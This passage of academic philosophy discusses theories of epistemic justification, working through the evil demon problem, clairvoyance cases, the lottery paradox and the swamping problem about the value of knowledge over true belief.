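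Goldman then distinguished two kinds of justification. A belief is strongly justified only if it comes from a process that is reliable in the believer's circumstances, and weakly justified if the process is unreliable but the believer is blameless. Norma's beliefs can be strongly justified, while Vicki's are only weakly justified. Laurence BonJour objected that this makes the two women justified in different ways, when they were supposed to be equally justified. Goldman could have counted every blameless belief as weakly justified, including Norma's. But then a belief caused by brainwashing would also qualify, and Robert Audi pointed out that a demon's victim seems to have more in her favour than a brainwashed person does.

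Sosa and Juan Comesaña also distinguished two senses of "justified". A belief is justified in the first sense if its source is reliable in the believer's own world, and in the second if its source is reliable in the evaluator's world. Sosa called these "apt" and "adroit" justification, before he used the words differently for the archer. Norma can truly say that Vicki's beliefs are justified in the second sense, because vision is reliable in Norma's world. Goldman doubted that ordinary people switch between these standards. Graham adds that if Vicki says "My beliefs are justified", she is wrong even in the second sense, because her senses are unreliable in her own world. It would be strange if Norma could truly call Vicki's beliefs justified but Vicki could not.

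Brad Majors and Sarah Sawyer instead require reliability in the believer's "home world", the environments that give her thoughts their content. Many philosophers hold that a person's surroundings help determine what her thoughts are about. Someone who grew up with a metal that only looked like gold, for example, would mean that metal by "gold". If these philosophers are right, a person who had spent her whole life in a vat could not share Norma's thoughts about trees, and the comparison in step 2 would fail.

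Comesaña had already noted that the deception could begin late, which creates a difficulty for replies of this kind. Suppose a woman lives normally for thirty years before the demon starts deceiving her. She can still think about trees, and she seems as justified as she was the day before. The home-world theory can give this result, since her senses are still reliable in the environment she came from. It has more trouble with a lifelong victim. If she has any justified beliefs, she must be reliable about something, and it is hard to say what. The theory also seems to imply that if nothing is really coloured, everyone's beliefs about colours are unjustified.

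### Graham's defence of reliability

Graham starts from Tyler Burge's proposal that a perceptual belief can be justified if it comes from a type of perceptual state that is reliable in normal circumstances, meaning those in which the perceptual system acquired its ability to represent things. These circumstances don't depend on who is speaking, and Cohen's clairvoyants have their own. But Graham thinks Burge doesn't explain why reliability elsewhere should help justify Vicki's beliefs in the vat, and compares it to the value of Scottish banknotes, which would buy coffee in Glasgow but not in a New Jersey café.

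Graham's own explanation relies on biological functions. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make noise, because hearts exist today as a result of past hearts pumping blood. Graham argues that human perception likewise has the function of reliably producing true beliefs. Perception works normally if it works as it did when it acquired that function. If a surgeon placed a heart in a dish and stimulated it with wires, it could beat exactly as it should without pumping blood. Vicki's perception also works as it should, although nothing around her is as it seems.

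Graham concludes that justification comes in grades. Vicki's beliefs have the lowest grade, which requires only normal functioning. Norma's also have the next grade, because her circumstances are normal too. The lowest grade improves on Goldman's weak justification, since both women's beliefs have it and those of a victim of brainwashing presumably don't.

Graham accepts that the defence has a limit. Evolution can favour unreliable perception when some errors do little harm. A rabbit that often senses danger where there is none may survive better than one that misses a fox. So a creature could have experiences just like Norma's but perception that was never reliable, even in the circumstances that shaped it. Internalists would say that its perceptual beliefs are as justified as hers, but Graham says they are not justified at all. His theory therefore explains the intuition about Vicki only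 if her perception has the right kind of history.

### What Vicki's evidence is

Kelly (2025), in *The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence*, compares the demon to a murderer who frames a butler by planting the butler's fingerprints and DNA. Rational investigators conclude that the butler is guilty, and the plan works only because they respond sensibly to evidence. Kelly thinks the demon does the same thing on nearly every subject at once, so its victims have strong but misleading evidence and their beliefs are rational.

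This conflicts with Williamson's view that a person's evidence is all and only what she knows, since Vicki knows almost nothing about her surroundings. Williamson once suggested that someone in her position still knows how things appear to her. Kelly replies that people may rarely form beliefs about appearances. He imagines two victims who both believe there is a red wall ahead because it looks that way. Only one of them also believes that it looks that way, and it would be odd if only that victim were rational.

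Kelly concludes that evidence can include experiences as well as known facts. A headache can justify someone's belief that she has one, while the evidence for global warming includes public facts such as the retreat of the glaciers. A climate scientist in the normal world therefore has more evidence than her deceived counterpart, though both have enough to believe rationally. Kelly argues that the extra evidence still matters because it can make the difference between rational belief and knowledge.

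Fingerprints on a murder weapon usually point to the murderer, so reliabilists can treat the investigators' belief about the butler as a rare error from a reliable method. The butler case therefore doesn't settle the dispute with them. They can't explain the vat case this way, because forming beliefs from experience fails there almost every time.

If Vicki's beliefs are justified, even the comparative claim that justified beliefs are true more often than unjustified ones on the same questions could have been false. Suppose that another victim, Vera, ignores her experiences and believes whatever she would like to be true about her surroundings. Vera's beliefs are unjustified, but both women are nearly always wrong. The case gives us no reason to doubt that careful people do better than careless ones in the actual world. Reliability in some other setting might also still matter to justification,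 so the case does not establish Pollock and Cruz's conclusion that the two are unrelated.

### Norman the clairvoyant

*Justification, Reasons and Truth* (Schnee, 2010) quotes BonJour's example of the opposite case. Under conditions that usually hold, Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects. He has no evidence about whether clairvoyance is possible or whether he has it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe that the President is in New York City. He is right, but he has no evidence about where the President is.

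BonJour thinks Norman's belief is unjustified because it is irrational from Norman's point of view, and reliability that Norman knows nothing about can't make up for that. Keith Lehrer gave a similar example about Mr Truetemp, whose surgeon has secretly implanted a device that gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature. Truetemp believes it is 104 degrees, but he has no idea why the thought occurred to him and has never checked such thoughts against a thermometer.

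The condition that Goldman added because of Jones, who ignored his parents' testimony about his memories, might also keep Norman's belief from counting as justified. Norman could have asked himself where his belief came from. Most adults who asked this would give the belief up, because they know that sudden convictions about where politicians are tend to be wrong. But BonJour specified that Norman has no evidence against being clairvoyant. If he has none, it is unclear what reliable reasoning would lead him to abandon a true belief.

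Goldman's normal-worlds theory also implies that Norman's belief is unjustified, since clairvoyance is not reliable in normal worlds. But for the same reason, it wrongly implies that the beliefs of Cohen's clairvoyants are unjustified.

Graham can treat the two cases differently. He says Truetemp's device produces no justification because the way Truetemp acquired it did not give it a function for him. The same would be true of Norman's clairvoyance if it were a lucky accident, whereas the inhabitants of Cohen's world could have evolved their faculties. But suppose Norman inherited his clairvoyance from ancestors it had helped to survive, and nobody ever told him. Graham's theory then seems to give his belief some initial justification, although he has no more reason to trust it than before.

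A reliabilist could reply that a small child is justified in believing what she sees, even though she has no reason to trust her eyes. BonJour's supporters can answer that the child's visual experience gives her grounds for her belief, while Norman has a belief with no experience or other grounds to support it. This answer concedes that a person can be justified without an argument for her own reliability.

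Norman could be right more often than people whose beliefs are justified, such as newspaper readers who are right about the President's whereabouts 95 per cent of the time. But his beliefs need not stay unjustified. Suppose he checks ten of them and finds that all are right. If a guesser had a one-in-four chance of getting each one right, he would get all ten right about once in a million attempts, so Norman would now have an excellent reason to trust his power. People who can check their results will often discover that a method is reliable, so lasting cases of reliable but unjustified belief are harder to find.

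### The lottery paradox

In 1961 the philosopher Henry Kyburg described a puzzle about beliefs that are very likely to be true. Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets, exactly one of which will win.

1. A person is justified in believing anything that has a probability of at least 0.99 on her evidence.
2. Each ticket has a 0.999 chance of losing, so she is justified in believing of each ticket that it will lose.
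3. If she is justified in believing each of several things, she is justified in believing all of them together.
4. Therefore, she is justified in believing that every ticket will lose.

But she knows that one ticket will win. If she believes of every ticket that it will lose, 999 of her 1,000 beliefs will be true and one will be false. Raising the probability threshold doesn't help, because a larger lottery can always meet it. A lottery with 10,000 tickets, for example, meets a threshold of 0.9999.

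Kyburg gave up step 3, as some philosophers do in response to the paradox of the preface. Others give up step 1 and say that the odds alone don't justify believing that a ticket will lose. Nadia could know from a newspaper, but not from the odds, that her ticket had lost. *Justification, knowledge and normality* makes a similar claim about justification. A report in *The Guardian* can justify someone in believing that Arsenal lost, even if more than one in 1,000 such reports is wrong.

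Adler (2005), in *Reliabilist Justification (or Knowledge) as a Good Truth-Ratio*, looks for the same contrast between two beliefs about one object. In his example, exactly one in every 1,000 of a factory's products is defective. The first inspector plays video games and passes everything, so he is right 999 times in 1,000. The second carefully tests each product with a detector and makes about three mistakes in 1,000. Adler argues that only the second inspector can be justified in believing outright that a particular product is sound, even though the first is more reliable. The first inspector's method guarantees an error in every 1,000 products, while the second might make none.

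I don't think this example works. If the careful inspector's error rate is the same for sound and defective products, she makes nearly all her mistakes by rejecting sound products. When she passes a product, she is right 99.9997 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent for her colleague. When she rejects one, it is defective only about a quarter of the time. Adler does the same calculation for a third inspector, who takes the factory's defect rate into account, but the result also applies to the products the careful inspector passes. Reliabilists can therefore say that her belief is better justified because it is more reliable. The newspaper is a better example because it can be less reliable than the odds.

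### Martin Smith's proposal

Martin Smith, who defended justified false beliefs against Littlejohn, offers an explanation. He thinks evidence justifies a belief only if it gives the belief normal support, meaning that the belief's being false despite the evidence would call for an explanation. "Normal" doesn't mean frequent here. Tim may normally be home by six even if he is often late, as long as each delay has an explanation, such as a breakdown or a late meeting.

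If *The Guardian* printed the wrong result, there would have to be some explanation, such as a reporter's mistake. If a particular ticket wins a fair lottery, no special explanation is necessary, because one of the tickets had to win. The report therefore provides normal support for believing the printed result, while the odds don't provide normal support for believing that a particular ticket lost.

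The same idea explains a legal example. A hundred prisoners are exercising in a yard when 99 of them attack a guard. There is a 0.99 chance that a prisoner picked at random took part, but many people think it would be wrong to punish him on that basis. They might accept an eyewitness's identification, even though witnesses can be wrong more than 1 per cent of the time. A witness's mistake would need an explanation, but the random prisoner's innocence would not, because we already know that one of the hundred is innocent.

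Smith can keep step 3 of the lottery argument. On his account, a justified belief is true in all the most normal situations that fit the evidence, so a person's justified beliefs can always be true together. *Justification, knowledge and normality* objects to this with an example about an eye test. A patient reads a long series of clear letters, and the doctor says she made exactly one mistake. Misreading any particular letter would call for an explanation, and so would a false report from the doctor. Her belief about each letter and her belief in the doctor's report therefore all seem to have the support Smith requires, but they cannot all be true.

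Smith could say that some of the letters have less normal support than others, but the patient may be unable to tell which. He could also say that the doctor's remark leaves her without justification for her belief about any letter, which seems too sceptical when she has misread only one. He can't treat the doctor's remark like the claim that a book contains errors, which he thinks has only statistical support.

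If Smith is right, someone who believes only what has normal support may be right less often than someone who believes whatever is probable enough. Justification would then not simply be a way of getting as many true beliefs as possible. But beliefs with normal support could still mostly be true. A ticket holder can have a credence of 0.999 that she will lose without believing it outright, so the lottery is no objection to the arguments about accurate credences.

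### Reasons as facts

Schnee tries to maintain both that good reasons justify people's beliefs and that justified beliefs are likely to be true. He thinks they seem to conflict because philosophers assume that a person's reasons are states of her mind, which could be the same whatever the world was like. He proposes that reasons are facts, including facts about the outside world. Suppose a man sees his neighbour's cat on the fence and concludes that the neighbour is back from holiday. His reason is the fact that the cat is on the fence, which makes it likely that the neighbour is back.

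On this account, Norman's belief is unjustified because he has no reason for it. Schnee points out that BonJour's example therefore supports a requirement to have reasons but doesn't support internalism, since the reasons could be facts outside the mind.

Mistaken beliefs are harder to account for. The man might be looking at a cardboard cat on the fence. Schnee's general answer is that a mistaken person's reasons are the best facts available to her. Here, the best available fact could be that something on the fence looks just like the cat. In a complete hallucination, the only facts available are about the person's own experience. If a father hallucinates the sound of his baby crying, his reason for believing that the baby is hungry is that he seems to hear crying. Schnee thinks this can justify his belief, though less well than real crying would.

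By the same reasoning, Vicki's beliefs could be justified, but less well than Norma's. Schnee also requires that a person's reasons make her belief likely to be true, but appearances in the vat are almost always misleading. He does not specify the kind of likelihood and allows that it could be likelihood in normal worlds, so, like Goldman, he still has to say which situations count.

The lottery is a problem for Schnee too. In one of his examples, the fact that someone bought only one ticket makes it likely that they didn't win. If a good reason is just a fact that makes a belief likely to be true, the ticket holder has a good reason to believe outright that she will lose. Schnee would need a further condition, perhaps one like Smith's, to explain why she shouldn't.

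The table assumes the usual verdict on each case, which some philosophers reject.

| Case | What the believer has | What is missing | What follows for the truth-connection | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicki in the vat | Experiences and reasoning as good as Norma's | A method that is reliable where she is | Justified beliefs could be mostly false. | That they are mostly false in the actual world |
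| Norman | A reliable method | Any reason to trust it | Reliability is not enough for justification. | That justification doesn't require reliability |
| The lottery ticket | A 0.999 chance of being right | Justification for outright belief | High probability is not enough for justified outright belief. | That justified beliefs are usually improbable |

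## What justification adds to a belief that is already true

On the day the stream was flowing, Ruth and Owen both got the walk they wanted. Ruth believed there was water in the gorge because she had seen it that morning, and Owen believed it for no particular reason. A friend deciding whom to trust should have trusted Ruth, since people who look are right more often than people who believe something for no reason. But both beliefs were true, and it is hard to say what made Ruth's better.

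### The road to Larissa

The problem goes back to Plato's *Meno* (translated by W. R. M. Lamb, 1924). Socrates asks Meno to compare a man who knows the way to Larissa with one who has never been there but has a correct opinion about the way. Both will guide others there equally well. Meno objects that the man with knowledge will always find the way, while the other will find it only sometimes. Socrates replies that a person with a correct opinion is right for as long as he has it. Meno then wonders why anyone should prize knowledge more than correct opinion, a question now known as the Meno problem.

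Plato has Socrates answer by comparing true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, a legendary sculptor whose works could supposedly move. An untethered statue is worth little because it runs away. True opinions likewise do a great deal of good while they stay, but they soon leave unless a person ties them down by working out the reason for them. They then become knowledge and last.

Suppose Daphne and Simon both believe, correctly, that the left fork leads to Larissa. Daphne has studied a map, while Simon just liked the look of the road. Larissa is to the north, but after a mile the road bends south to avoid a marsh. Simon decides he must have been wrong and turns back. Daphne remembers the marsh from the map and keeps walking.

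Daphne's justification helped her keep a true belief, but it would have made no difference on a straight road. A more stubborn Simon would also have reached Larissa. Good reasoning can even make someone lose a true belief. If vandals had turned a signpost around, Daphne might sensibly have followed it the wrong way, while the stubborn Simon would have ignored it and stayed on the right road. Socrates goes on to say that a correct opinion is no worse a guide to action than knowledge.

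Olsson's *In Defense of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Swamping Problem* (2009) defends a modern version of Plato's answer. He thinks a true belief is more likely to last if it came from a reliable method, provided the person keeps some record of where she got it. If Daphne had forgotten seeing a map, she might have turned back too.

### Whether true belief is enough

In two papers from 1991 and 1992, Crispin Sartwell argued that knowledge is simply true belief, though he did not count guesses as beliefs. *Epistemic Means and Ends* (Hofmann 2005) reconstructs Sartwell's main argument roughly as follows.

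1. Knowledge is the goal of inquiry.
2. Truth is at least part of that goal.
3. Justification is merely a means to truth.
4. If something is merely a means to part of a goal, it does not belong in the description of the goal.
5. Therefore, justification is not part of knowledge.

Daphne's goal, for example, is to be in Larissa. The map helps her get there, but having it is not part of her goal.

Pierre Le Morvan objected that a means to a goal can also be part of that goal, as health may be part of happiness. Hofmann replies that Le Morvan misreads Sartwell, who called justification a means to truth, not to knowledge. Justification isn't part of what makes a belief true, so premise 3 doesn't assume the conclusion.

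A critic could instead say that people also want justification for its own sake. Sartwell answered that inquiry would then have two goals that can conflict, which would make knowledge an incoherent notion. But Aikin (2010), in *‘Knowledge Is True Belief’ Rebutted*, points out that a good sport must both play well and follow the rules. The idea of a good sport is coherent even though someone can often play better by cheating.

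Premise 1 is also open to doubt. Perhaps inquirers want only true beliefs, and "knowledge" is a word for true beliefs reached in a certain way. Sartwell would then be right that true belief is what matters, even though he is wrong about what "knowledge" means. As Hofmann notes, one can accept that justification is merely a means without accepting that knowledge is true belief.

An example from John Hawthorne seems to support Sartwell's use of "know". Suppose someone asks how many people in a room know that Vienna is the capital of Austria. Goldman and Olsson (2009), in *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge*, say that the right count includes everyone who has this information, even a person who got it from someone he knew to be untrustworthy. They add that a person either knows a truth or is ignorant of it. Someone who believes on poor grounds that Vienna is the capital isn't ignorant of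 the fact, so in some sense he must know it. They conclude that "know" has a weak sense, "believe truly", and a stronger sense that requires more.

Le Morvan (2005), in *Goldman on Knowledge as True Belief*, examines Goldman's earlier version of the story about a teacher counting her students. A teacher who hears a confident, correct answer normally assumes the student has some reason for it. But suppose Billy says that the capital of Austria is Vienna, and then that the capitals of France, Japan, Nigeria and New Zealand are Pienna, Sienna, Bienna and Lienna. His friend Sid has been whispering made-up names to him, and one happened to be right. Le Morvan thinks a teacher who found this out would hardly say Billy knew the capital of Austria. He also notes that Hawthorne never committed himself to a weak sense of "know".

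Aikin explains why people might talk as if true belief were enough for knowledge. In one example, Carl bets his house on the number three in a game of Keno because he loves the number, and he wins. If he says he knew three would come up, the dealer won't argue, because only the result affects the payout. Carl's wife would probably want a better reason than his love of the number. Aikin concludes that Carl's claim to have known is false and that the dealer is letting it pass.

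Aikin also argues that Sartwell's view is incompatible with intellectual modesty. If knowledge is just true belief, anyone who is aware of believing something has to think that she knows it, because believing it means taking it to be true. This objection is less damaging than it looks, because Littlejohn, who requires far more than truth for knowledge, also holds that nobody should believe what she admits she doesn't know. The Billy case is a better objection to Sartwell. Goldman and Olsson can accept the case more easily, since they can say that the teacher has switched to the stronger sense of "know".

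### The swamping problem

Even if Billy doesn't know the capital of Austria, he has the right answer, so a critic can ask why he should want anything more. Zagzebski (2003), in *The Search for the Source of Epistemic Good*, illustrates the problem with an espresso machine. A reliable machine is good to have because espresso is good, but a cup that tastes good is no better for having come from a reliable machine. Pritchard (2016), in *Veritism and Epistemic Value*, suggests imagining two identical cups, one from a reliable machine and one from an unreliable one that happened to work this time. Few people would pay more for the first.

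Here is the argument for justified beliefs, adapted from Pritchard's version.

1. If a property is valuable only as a means to some good, it adds no value to a thing that already has that good.
2. Justification is valuable only as a means to true belief.
3. Therefore, a justified true belief is no more valuable than an unjustified true belief.

This is the swamping problem, named because the value of truth seems to swamp the value of justification. Philosophers have mostly used it against process reliabilism, on which the value of justification seems to lie in reliability. But reliability is worth having only if the product is, and Zagzebski gives the example of a tap that drips reliably, which nobody is pleased to have.

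But premise 2 doesn't mention reliability. Laurence BonJour, who used Norman the clairvoyant against reliabilism, wrote that justification has "only an instrumental value, not an intrinsic one", because its role is to lead people to the truth. Zagzebski points out that his internalism therefore doesn't protect him from the argument. Likewise, the arguments from expected accuracy explain why Alice should look at her barometer before forming a credence, but not why an accurate credence is better if it came from a barometer rather than a guess.

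In *The Utility of Knowledge*, Campbell Brown (2012) compares justification to the colour of a banana. Shoppers choose yellow bananas over green ones because they can't see whether the fruit inside is ripe. If they could, they would have no reason to care about the colour. On this account, justification is valuable as a sign of truth, so it adds no value to a belief that is already true.

Premise 1 needs careful wording. In presenting the problem, Jonathan Kvanvig relied on the idea that a property adds no value if its own value depends on another property that is already present. Goldman and Olsson object with a choice between $1,000 and $1,000 plus a lottery ticket that has a 10 per cent chance of winning another $1,000. The ticket is valuable only because money is, but it obviously makes the second option better, because the prize would be on top of the first $1,000. By contrast, a bank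 certificate for a lump of gold adds no value, because its value comes entirely from gold the owner already has.

Pritchard himself thinks that philosophers have taken the conclusion too broadly. If premise 2 is about epistemic value, meaning value from the point of view of inquiry alone, then so is the conclusion. Someone can accept the conclusion and still say that justification has practical benefits, such as keeping Daphne on the road. This is a good way to explain why people prefer knowledge, but anyone who uses it concedes that a person who cares only about having true beliefs has no reason to prefer Ruth's belief to Owen's.

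### More true beliefs to come

Goldman and Olsson try to avoid that concession. They say a reliable method, like the lottery ticket, leads to a different good, because someone who has used the method successfully is likely to use it again and get more true beliefs.

In one example, a driver follows a satellite navigation system to Larissa. The system gives the correct turn at the first junction, either because it is reliable or by luck. She is more likely to get correct directions at the next junction if the system is reliable.

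The difference grows with the number of questions. Suppose two people have each just formed a true belief, one by a method that is right with probability 0.9 and the other by a method that is right with probability 0.5. Each then uses their own method on ten more questions, and the answers are independent.

| | Reliability 0.9 | Reliability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of further true beliefs | 9 | 5 |
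| Chance that at least eight are true | 93% | 5.5% |
| Chance that all ten are true | 35% | 0.1% |

These figures depend on what Goldman and Olsson present as four facts about ordinary life:

- Similar questions tend to come up again.
- A method that someone has used once is usually still available the next time.
- People tend to reuse a method if it seemed to work.
- A method that is reliable in one situation is usually reliable in similar ones.

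If the assumptions hold only partly, the advantage shrinks. Suppose each person uses the original method on only five of the ten questions and answers the others by a shared method with a reliability of 0.7. They will average 8 and 6 correct answers, instead of 9 and 5. If the navigation system breaks down permanently after the first junction, the advantage disappears.

Goldman and Olsson claim only that the four assumptions normally hold, so that knowledge is normally more valuable than mere true belief. Kvanvig thinks an adequate answer has to show that it always is. That seems too demanding, since people can sensibly call money valuable while admitting that some have died for it. The claim that the assumptions normally hold still needs evidence. Olsson, Tjøstheim and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *The Cognitive Basis of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Value Problem* that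 the original paper didn't provide it in detail. They argue from cognitive science that the assumptions describe what it is for an organism's beliefs to be adapted to its environment.

Pritchard's objection would apply even if the assumptions always held. A machine that will make good coffee tomorrow is worth more than one that won't, but this doesn't improve today's cup. Olsson accepts that the belief itself is no better, but says the person's whole state of having reached a true belief by a reliable method is what's valuable. *The Value of Knowledge* (2011), a Harvard seminar handout, warns that this reply is too easy. A cup of coffee with a Vermeer nearby is worth more than the coffee alone, but nobody would conclude that the painting had improved the coffee.

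Another objection in the handout is that raising the probability of something good isn't the same as helping to bring it about. A cash machine receipt showing a balance of a million dollars makes it more likely that the customer is rich, but it didn't make her rich. Olsson answers that things can have indicator value. Good results from a medical test, for instance, are good news even though they don't make the patient healthy. This is true, but good news, like the colour of a banana, stops mattering once someone knows the fact it indicates.

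As a repair, the handout suggests that people are more likely to keep a true belief, and to infer other truths from it, if it rests on a reliable method. The belief itself then helps to produce other true beliefs. Daphne can use her belief about the road to work out which villages she will pass. This meets both objections and is close to what Plato said.

Another objection is that false beliefs can indicate the same future success. Marta's inference from recent rain gave her a false belief this time, but if the inference is reliable, she can expect to be right about the gorge on most other days. Olsson replies that a surprise like hers makes people less likely to reuse a method, and that a true belief is also valuable in itself. This reply explains why Ruth's state is better than Marta's, but it also suggests that most of the extra value comes from having a reliable method, whether or not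 the belief it produced on a particular day was true.

Brown describes a limit that is harder to avoid. Suppose Bea has two beliefs. Someone who learns that the first is true and came from a reliable method has reason to be more optimistic about the second. But someone who learns that both are true has nothing left to be optimistic about. Brown imagines two dead people, Dee and Dum, who held exactly the same beliefs throughout their lives, all of them true. Dee got them from an excellent method, and Dum got them from an incredibly lucky astrologer. If only true beliefs matter, their lives were equally good from the point of view of inquiry. Brown expects many people to feel that Dee's was better, and further true beliefs cannot explain why.

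Goldman and Olsson have a second reply that could apply to Dee. They suggest that people first value reliable methods for their results and later come to value them independently, as they do with good motives. A kind motive seems good even when the act fails. Pritchard answers that a miser also comes to value money for its own sake, and that the miser is mistaken. Goldman and Olsson's account may well explain why people prefer Dee's life, but it doesn't show that they are right to prefer it.

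### Credit for getting it right

John Greco, Wayne Riggs and Ernest Sosa argue that a person who knows something deserves credit for being right, because she succeeded through her own ability, as Sosa's archer does when she hits the target because of her skill. By this reasoning, Dee deserves credit that Dum doesn't.

Zagzebski thinks that crediting a person for reaching a true belief can explain why the belief is better only if philosophers stop treating beliefs as products, since coffee tastes no better when the machine that made it gets the credit. She proposes that a belief is related to a person as an act is. An act can be better because of its motive, and a true belief can likewise be better because the person reached it out of a love of truth.

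The comparison is somewhat persuasive, since people admire a generous act more than the same act done for show. But it is controversial whether the motive makes the act better or only reflects well on the person. If it only reflects well on the person, Dee was a better inquirer than Dum, but her beliefs were no better than his. Jason Baehr goes further and argues that credit theories give reasons to deny that knowledge is more valuable than true belief.

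The idea that people deserve credit for what they know also fits some cases poorly. Jennifer Lackey describes a visitor to Chicago who learns the way to a famous tower by asking a passer-by. He seems to know the way, but most of the credit belongs to the passer-by.

Having a justified true belief also doesn't always earn someone credit for its truth. Smith, for example, deserves credit for reasoning sensibly about Jones's Ford, but his belief about Barcelona is true only by luck. At best, then, a credit theory explains why Ruth's belief is better than Owen's, since her eyesight explains her success, but it doesn't show that justification improves every true belief.

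### Where a belief came from

Zagzebski's coffee example assumes that a thing's origin doesn't affect its value unless the two are more closely connected, as an act is to its motive. Berit Brogaard objects that a valuable cause can add value to its effect even when the two are separate. The usual example, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge*, is a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. People value it more than an exact copy, and they value it for its own sake. A true belief might similarly be worth more because of where it came from.

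Diana's dress shows that two things can look exactly alike and differ in value. But people care about the dress because they already cared about Diana, not because of anything she did to the fabric. They care about a reliable espresso machine only because of the coffee. For a reliable method to add value to a true belief as Diana does to the dress, the method would have to be valuable apart from the true beliefs it produces. Anyone who accepts that it is has already rejected premise 2 of the swamping argument, and the dress gives no reason to reject it.

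Goldberg (2023), in *A novel Process Reliabilist response to the Swamping Problem*, appeals instead to the modal properties of beliefs formed by reliable types of process. Modal properties, such as sensitivity and safety, concern what could or would have been the case. For example, if the gorge had been dry that morning, Ruth would have seen that and not expected water, while Owen might have expected it anyway. This difference exists even if neither of them thinks about the gorge again, so a reply based on it doesn't need Goldman and Olsson's assumptions about the future. It could also distinguish Dee from Dum, whose astrologer could easily have misled him.

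Goldberg thinks the argument should interest anyone who regards truth as the only basic epistemic good, but such a person might still wonder why it matters what someone would have believed in a situation that never arose. After a journey without a crash, a passenger who wore a seat belt is no safer than one who didn't, though wearing it was sensible because nobody knew in advance that there would be no crash. Defenders of the swamping argument can say the same about Ruth's decision to look before she formed a belief.

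### What the swamping premise implies about false beliefs

J. Adam Carter and Benjamin Jarvis argued in 2012 that premise 1 of the swamping argument proves too much. If a means adds nothing when the good it leads to is already present, they think, then it must also add nothing when that good has already failed to appear. A reliable espresso machine doesn't improve a bad cup of coffee either. With some further plausible assumptions, they reach an unwelcome conclusion:

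1. Justification adds no value to a true belief, because the belief already has the good that justification is a means to.
2. Justification adds no value to a false belief, because that good has failed to appear.
3. Every belief is either true or false.
4. Therefore, justification never adds value to any belief.

Carter and Jarvis take this as a reason to distrust the swamping premise. Marta's justified false belief seems better than Idris's, which came from wishful thinking. If justification adds something to Marta's false belief, it could also add something to Ruth's true one.

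Julien Dutant replied in 2013 that the swamping premise still holds, and distinguished a belief's value from its expected value. Suppose a true belief is worth 1 and a false one 0, and that justified beliefs are true 90 per cent of the time and unjustified ones 50 per cent.

| | Expected value before anyone knows the truth | Value if true | Value if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified belief | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
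| Unjustified belief | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The justified belief is worth more than the unjustified one in the first column, but the two are worth the same in the other two columns. These results are consistent because justification increases the number of true beliefs without making any individual true or false belief better. A person with 100 justified beliefs can expect 90 to be true, while a person with 100 unjustified ones can expect 50. People nearly always have to form beliefs before they know the truth, so they very likely learn to value justification.

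This makes Carter and Jarvis's conclusion much easier to accept. Marta still seems to have done better than Idris, even now that everyone can see the dry gorge. A defender of the swamping premise can say that this judgement is about how they reasoned, and that Marta's way of reasoning is the one to encourage. Someone who thinks her belief itself is better has to find another source of value.

In 2018, Kurt Sylvan rejected the assumption that justification can get its value from truth only by being a means to it. On his view, believing for good reasons is a way of respecting the value of truth. Similarly, visiting a friend's grave is worthwhile because the friend mattered, even though it does nothing for the friend. This view explains the difference between Marta, who respected the truth but missed it, and Idris, who was thinking about what would please him. It also explains why Dee's life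 seems better than Dum's. The drawback is that truth is no longer the only thing worth caring about in a belief, even if everything else depends on it. Bjelde's 2020 response to Carter and Jarvis takes another approach, which, according to Goldberg, relies on treating evidence, rather than truth, as the basic epistemic good.

### Whether luck takes anything away

Even if justification improves a true belief, knowledge requires something more, as Smith's lucky belief about Barcelona shows. In 1985 Mark Kaplan argued that this further requirement adds nothing of value, and that it does not matter whether a justified true belief is a Gettier case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that because Gettier cases are presumably rare, people could easily mistake the value of justified true belief for the value of knowledge.

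Smith does seem to have lost something, because he also believes falsely that Jones owns a Ford, and he may be disappointed if he asks to borrow it. He will presumably give up his belief about Barcelona too when he learns that the car is rented. Henry has no false belief about the barn in front of him, but if he keeps driving, he will mistake the next facade for a barn.

Kaplan can reply that these are losses of other true beliefs, or of the same belief later. They don't show that the lucky belief is worse while the person holds it. Ordinary knowledge can also involve an error, as in the case of the speaker's handouts.

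Katie's case is a better test. A burglar replaced her pen with an identical one, and she still falsely believes that the pen on the table is the one she left there. Suppose she only wants to write a shopping list and never finds out about the burglary. Her true belief that there is a pen on the table serves her as well as it would have if nobody had broken in. Greco, Riggs and Sosa can still say that she deserves no credit for being right. If they are correct, she lacks something valuable, even though she has a true belief that there is a pen on the table and can write her list just as well without what she lacks.

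## Whether justification is worth having when it does not lead to truth

Katie's belief about the pen served her well because it was true. A person can also have good grounds for her beliefs even though few of them are true. Suppose Hugo recruits staff for a chain of shops. He asks every applicant the same questions, takes notes and tries to ignore first impressions. After ten years, his employer compares his predictions with how the recruits performed and finds that those he rated highest did no better than the rest. His colleague Ines, who relied on star signs, predicted just as badly. What reason did Hugo have to be so careful?

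One answer is that justification matters only as a guide to truth, because truth is what belief aims at. On this view, standards of justification that don't favour truth have no value. Weiner (2005), in *Why Does Justification Matter?*, quotes William Alston's 1985 remark that someone who believes on inadequate grounds makes a bad move in "the truth-seeking game", even if he isn't to blame for it.

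This seems right about what Hugo should do now. The comparison is evidence, and once he has seen it, his interviews no longer justify his predictions. Someone who knows that her grounds are no guide to truth doesn't seem justified in relying on them. The difficult cases involve people who don't know this, such as Hugo in his first year or Vicki in her vat. Hugo seems to have done better than Ines in some way, and the first answer doesn't explain how.

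### Living up to one's own standards

Richard Foley's answer is that Hugo met his own standards. In Foley's 1987 book, as Alston (1989) explains in *Foley's Theory of Epistemic Rationality*, the goal is to have true beliefs now and no false ones. A belief is rational for a person if, after careful enough reflection, she would think that holding it was an effective way to pursue that goal, even if she would be wrong about that. In most cases, this means she would think she had a good argument for the belief and would find no good reason to doubt the premises.

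Foley later described rationality as "making oneself invulnerable to intellectual self-criticism" (quoted in First Things' *Irrationality and Intellectual Flaws*). He accepted that a brain in a vat could achieve this even if its opinions were massively unreliable. Part of the motivation, according to the publisher's summary of *Intellectual Self-Trust, Rational Belief, and Invulnerability to Self-Criticism* (Foley 2009), is that nobody can banish sceptical worries completely, so inquiry always involves some trust.

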